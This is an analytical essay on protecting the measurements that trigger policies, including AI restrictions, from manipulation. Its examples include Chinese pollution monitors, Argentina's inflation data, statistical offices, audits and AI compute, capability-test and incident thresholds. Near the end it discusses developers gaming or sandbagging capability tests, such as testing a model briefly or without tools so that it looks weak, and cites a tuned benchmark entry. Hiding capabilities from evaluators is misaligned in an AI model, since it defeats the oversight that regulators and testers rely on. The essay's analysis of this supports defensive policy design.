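Opponents of an AI tax or limit who can't get a waiver may try to change the number that triggers it. One defence is to prevent them from controlling the measurement. China did this with air pollution after city governments had reported their own "blue sky" days for years, and researchers have studied the results closely.

### Automatic air monitors in China

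Between 2012 and 2014, China's central government switched cities to automatic monitors that reported pollution in real time. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from just before and just after the switch at 654 stations. Reported levels of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. Actual pollution is unlikely to have risen that much at the switch, so most of the increase was probably pollution that officials had been hiding. According to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), reported pollution rose in more than 70 per cent of the 123 cities, although only 33 of the increases were statistically significant.

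The result held up when Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, repeated the analysis with different weather data and methods. Satellite measurements showed no jump across the full sample, which suggests that the change was in the reports rather than the air. Such a large gap is unlikely to be explained by technical differences that might make new instruments read slightly higher than old ones.

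Automation stopped officials from entering false numbers, but they could still interfere with the air reaching a monitor. Caixin Global's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018) describes officials in Jiangxi and Henan using "mist cannons" to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed gauze into the samplers and sometimes removed it when the readings became suspiciously low.

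Other cities did reduce air pollution, but mainly near the monitors. *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used satellite data to compare areas near the monitors with areas farther away. After monitoring was automated, pollution within 3 kilometres of a monitor was 3.2 per cent lower than in unmonitored areas, while the effect on whole cities was too small to distinguish from zero. People living near the monitors benefited, but the readings became a worse guide to the air elsewhere. The gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities with a history of manipulating their data.

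In 2016 the central government also took over running the pollution-monitoring stations from the cities. It divided the country into 12 lots, gave them to six private firms and paid the firms itself. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities responded by giving their assigned firm other government contracts. The share of cities with such a contract rose from about 12.5 to 29 per cent. After a city signed one, its reported pollution fell, but satellite readings did not.

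The increase in contracts came only from cities whose leaders were 57 or younger, and so young enough for promotion. A possible innocent reason for the contracts, that a firm with staff already in a city would be a convenient supplier, would not explain this age difference. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion undid 65 to 130 per cent of the reform's benefit in the cities that signed these contracts.

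### Online prices in Argentina

An outside measurement is safer still if the government has no contact with the people who make it. From October 2007 to March 2011, software run from MIT recorded online supermarket prices every day. In *Online and Official Price Indexes*, Cavallo (2013) combined these prices using the official weights for each type of product. Argentina's online inflation averaged 20.14 per cent a year, compared with 8.38 per cent in the corresponding official figures.

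The method worked well in countries without a scandal. Average online and official inflation were 3.00 and 3.19 per cent in Chile, and 27.43 and 29.38 per cent in Venezuela. A law could therefore have required officials to use the online figure if it differed from the official one by more than three percentage points over several years. On these averages, the rule would have replaced Argentina's official figure but not Chile's or Venezuela's. The comparison would need to cover a long period because online and official inflation sometimes diverged for months in Venezuela and Brazil.

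Cavallo and Rigobon (2016) point out in *The Billion Prices Project* that working from abroad protected the researchers when Argentina's government began fining local economists in 2011. But the online index did not stop the government from publishing false figures, so a trigger would need something like the three-point rule to switch from the official figures to the online index.

Online data also leave gaps. Argentina's main online price series came from one supermarket chain and covered food, drink and household goods, which made up just under half of the official index. Most services had no online prices. If payments had depended on that chain's website, the government would have had a reason to press the chain to post lower prices.

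### Which social conditions leave a trace

Few governance or wellbeing conditions are as easy to observe as a supermarket price, but night lights give a rough check on GDP, and data from payroll companies can provide one on employment. Outsiders can detect internet shutdowns from network traffic. Elections lost by the ruling party, leaders who outstay their term limits and journalists in prison are also fairly easy to count. Little and Meng relied on facts like these when they questioned the global decline in democracy scores.

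In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used countable facts to predict experts' scores. They found that democracy had declined, but that the decline started later and was milder than some of the original indices showed. The method could flag a country whose expert score had moved far from the prediction, but it could not show which was wrong, because a government that frightens judges in private may leave the countable facts unchanged.

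Outsiders can observe few signs of judicial independence or corruption. A university might count how often ministers obey rulings against them, but judges who are afraid of the government will issue fewer such rulings. Life satisfaction leaves no physical trace, but an independent pollster can ask about it without the government's help if the government lets the interviewers work and people feel safe answering.

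### Protecting the people who produce the figures

Where no outside measurement exists, a trigger depends on the honesty and job security of the people who produce its data. Fixed terms should make it harder for a government to replace a statistician who publishes bad news, but Bureau of Labor Statistics commissioner Erika McEntarfer was dismissed in the second year of a four-year term (Government Executive, 2025). The law lets a president remove the commissioner early, so the term only limits how long a commissioner can stay. Allowing dismissal only for stated misconduct or incapacity would give more protection, but it would also make a poor manager harder to replace.

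The EU strengthened its rules on appointing and removing chief statisticians in 2015, but these did not protect Andreas Georgiou, Greece's former chief statistician, whose opponents used the criminal courts. A Greek court convicted him in 2017. Statisticians may also need legal protection for figures they compile in good faith.

The cross-country evidence on independent statistical offices is disappointing. Briviba, Frey and colleagues (*Governments manipulate official Statistics*, 2024) studied 195 countries from 2013 to 2019 and treated the gap between official GDP and GDP predicted from night lights as a sign of manipulation. They did not find a smaller gap where the statistical office was independent or where the press was free, though they had expected both. They also cite a World Bank finding that countries with independent offices tend to have better statistics overall.

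Both results can be true, because an office may publish detailed figures on time and still manipulate an important one. The study also shows only correlations. Greece created an independent office because its figures had been false, so past manipulation can lead to independence and hide the benefits of that independence. Briviba and colleagues found more apparent manipulation in decentralised countries, which gives some support to China's decision to stop provincial officials from calculating provincial GDP.

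Published revision rules are meant to stop a government from changing its method at a convenient moment. A statistical office could announce changes a year ahead and publish the old and new series side by side, while the law states which one to use. Argentina's GDP-linked securities had a rule for adjusting to a new base year, and investors won their case under it after about nine years. The drawback of advance notice is that statisticians must keep using a figure they know to be inferior for at least a year. Nobody seems to have tested whether such rules reduce manipulation.

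The evidence on outside audits is better. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment on factory pollution audits. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

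China's monitoring firms were also paid and assigned centrally, but the cities could still give them other work. A ban on raters selling advice to the governments they rate, the conflict that World Bank staff complained about, therefore has to cover all other business between them. The ban should probably also continue for some years after the rating work ends, or a firm could be lenient in the hope of a later contract. Fisman and colleagues suggest that China may have avoided a ban because it would have discouraged firms from bidding to run the monitors. A country with only a few competent auditors would have to pay them more to give up that business.

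### What a safer trigger costs

The trigger's design can also reduce the incentive to manipulate an index. A graduated schedule reduces the gain from a small false improvement, as the earlier models of cliffs and schedules showed. But its early steps may be too weak to help in a sudden crisis, and small random errors in the index will keep changing the policy slightly.

Using several indicators helps only if the rule for combining them suits the threat. Take the earlier example of a threshold at 50 and a standard error of 2, and suppose the indicators' errors are independent.

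| Rule for a restriction trigger | False alarm, true score 51 | Correct alarm, true score 48 | Indicators to falsify to be sure of blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 31% | 84% | 1 |
| Both of two | 10% | 71% | 1 |
| Either of two | 52% | 97% | 2 |
| Two of three | 23% | 93% | 2 |

If a trigger requires two indicators to fall, a government that controls either one can block it. Requiring two out of three to fall is better in every respect than relying on a single indicator, but three unconnected producers are hard to find. V-Dem and the Corruption Perceptions Index would not count as two independent sources, because the Corruption Perceptions Index uses V-Dem data.

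Waiting for two bad readings in a row has the same weakness and also delays any response by a year. A government could keep the policy from ever being triggered by improving its score every second year.

Expiry dates limit the damage from a mistake, but their effect depends greatly on whether a single restriction or the whole law expires. A restriction could end after a year unless the newest score was still below the threshold, so that one bad reading would not have permanent effects. If the whole law expired, its opponents would only need to block a renewal. US emergency unemployment benefits ended that way in December 2013.

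### Starting a review instead of a sanction

A threshold could instead require the government to hold a public review. Britain has used a mild version of this since 1997. When inflation is more than one percentage point from its target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter explaining why and what the Bank will do. The letter carries no penalty, so there is little reason to falsify inflation to avoid it.

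In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) favour a similar use of AI indicators. They advise caution about automatic "trip wires" because people find it hard to set thresholds in advance, disagree about what crossing one means, and cannot foresee what response will suit the circumstances. They note that AI has already passed several remarkable milestones without a dramatic change in policy.

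That last observation could equally support automatic rules, since nobody had committed to act when AI reached those milestones. But a review has an advantage for social indicators, because reviewers can ask whether AI caused the change.

The main weakness of a review is that it may lead to nothing. The US State Department's trafficking specialists examined the evidence every year and still lost most of their reported disputes with diplomats in 2015. An AI review would be harder to ignore if an outside body ran it, published its evidence and had a deadline of, say, four months. The law could also require the restriction to start at the deadline unless a minister publishes reasons for refusing it. A minister would then have to refuse in public, but some of the incentive to manipulate the score would return.

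A review also cannot give a government the programmes it needs to respond. Sarma and colleagues accept that workforce policy can wait for visible job losses or wage changes, but warn that retraining programmes and better benefit systems take years to prepare. A government that started building them only after a review of mass unemployment would be too late to help many workers.

### A pause on automated benefit decisions

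The safeguards are easier to judge together in one example. Suppose a country called Arden licenses software that decides claims for public benefits. An earlier government passed a law that stops new licences if Arden falls below 0.5 on a rule-of-law index, which experts score from 0 to 1. That government reasoned that people wrongly refused benefits by a computer need an independent court to appeal to.

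The benefits ministry wants the software because it saves money, and the companies want to sell it. The president would like a better score even without the software. Caseworkers who might lose their jobs would gain from a lower score, but they have no access to the people who produce the score.

To manipulate this index, Arden's government would have to influence its publisher or its experts. Controlling the statistical office would not help, so protecting the office's statisticians would not make the trigger safer. The government might offer the publisher a research contract, but a ban on the publisher doing business with governments it rates would prevent this. It might also try to identify the Ardenian experts, as India's government reportedly did with contributors to a democracy index, and threaten their jobs. Keeping the experts' names secret would help protect them but would reduce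 outside scrutiny.

A government could lawfully try to inflate its score by creating an impressive new appeals tribunal with hardly any staff, which might lead some experts to raise their ratings. A second indicator, such as how long claimants wait for a hearing, would expose this if someone outside the government collected the data.

Timing would be a serious problem even without manipulation. If the president dismissed Arden's senior judges in February 2027, an index as quick as V-Dem would show it in March 2028. Waiting for a second bad reading would delay the pause until March 2029, and the ministry could license software without restriction until then. A sensible compromise would be to start a four-month review after the first reading and make the pause automatic only after the second.

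A graduated rule could work better than a pause. For instance, human caseworkers might have to recheck none of the software's refusals at a score of 0.6 and all of them at 0.4, with the share rising evenly as the score falls. Raising the score by 0.02 within that range would then spare the ministry from rechecking a tenth of the refusals, whereas under the original rule the same increase could determine whether any new licence was possible.

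The ministry could also get around the rule without changing the score. It might extend old licences to new benefits, or claim that the software only gives advice because a clerk approves each decision with one click. Protecting the index would prevent neither, so the law would have to cover extensions and require evidence that the clerks sometimes disagreed with the software.

A deeper objection is that the rule relies on the wrong measure. Australia's "robodebt" scheme used averaged income data to demand money from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients, many of whom did not owe it. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm. Both countries score near the top of rule-of-law rankings, so a trigger like Arden's would not have detected either scandal. A court case helped end robodebt, which supports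 the idea that courts matter but not the use of a national score to decide when the software is safe.

Testing the decisions would be more direct. An outside body could draw 1,000 refusals at random every three months and have independent caseworkers decide them again. If 5 per cent were wrong, the standard error would be about 0.7 percentage points, so the test could easily distinguish that from an error rate of 10 per cent. It would also identify the faulty system without penalties for every supplier. The ministry could still hide records or influence the caseworkers, but an auditor could check for both far more easily than for pressure on anonymous experts.

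### Triggers based on compute, tests and incidents

Rules for the most advanced AI models also use measures closer to the technology, but AI companies often produce these themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, compares possible thresholds by when the figure becomes known, how easily people can agree on a way to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it.

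| Measure | When it is known | Who could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | The developer |
| Capability tests | After training | The developer, or a tester it pays |
| Incident reports | After harm or a near miss | The developer or user who should report |
| National governance score | Often a year or more after the change | The rated government, or the publisher |

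The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute, the amount of calculation used to build it, exceeded 10²⁵ operations. Developers can estimate this figure in advance, and companies that run data centres may be able to verify it. But compute is a poor guide to how people will use a model, and developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount. If a new method cut the compute a model needed from 3 × 10²⁵ operations to 0.9 × 10²⁵, an equally capable model would fall below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend using compute only as an easy first filter, before closer checks.

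Capability tests measure something closer to the danger than national indices do, such as whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but they become less useful over time. MMLU, which tests expert knowledge in 57 subjects, was meant to stay difficult, but Sarma and colleagues report that the best scores rose from about 43 per cent in 2020 to 86.4 per cent in 2023. They also describe how Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking and released a different version.

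Meta wanted to look better, but if a high score triggered restrictions, a developer would gain from making its model look weak, perhaps by testing it briefly or without useful tools. Evidence of inflated scores therefore shows that developers can influence tests, but not how often they would hide a dangerous ability. Independent testers with full access to the model could reduce this risk, especially if the developer could not choose or pay them.

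Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, but a threshold on the number of reports would penalise honesty, because a company that searched carefully for problems would reach it before one that ignored them. Bommasani and colleagues note that compliance is low even where reporting adverse reactions to vaccines is mandatory, and suggest protecting those who report. American aviation accepts confidential safety reports for this reason. A serious incident could reasonably start an investigation, but a simple count of incidents is a poor trigger for sanctions.

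Companies may also decide that a rule does not apply to them. New York City requires audits of some automated hiring tools but gives employers broad discretion to decide whether their tools are covered. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders could not tell which.

Because all these measures become outdated, Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to replace the metric as well as move the threshold. The EU's AI Act allows some of this by letting regulators consider other evidence, such as a model's test results and number of users, and letting a scientific panel alert them to a risky model below the compute threshold. But companies can lobby whoever has the power to change a rule. To limit the influence of lobbying, governments could publish the reasons for every change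 and not apply a looser threshold to a model already under review.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' own safety triggers are too inward-looking and should partly depend on outside measures of social impact. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in particular scenarios, such as a cyberattack that spreads to laboratories. Some might deposit money that they would lose if they failed to act. A deposit could make a promise more credible, but someone would still have to decide whether the scenario had happened, and a company with a large deposit would have good reason to dispute that it had. Mengesha also warns that false alarms create pressure to relax standards, and that without continued funding, live indicators turn into occasional checks that give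 no early warning.
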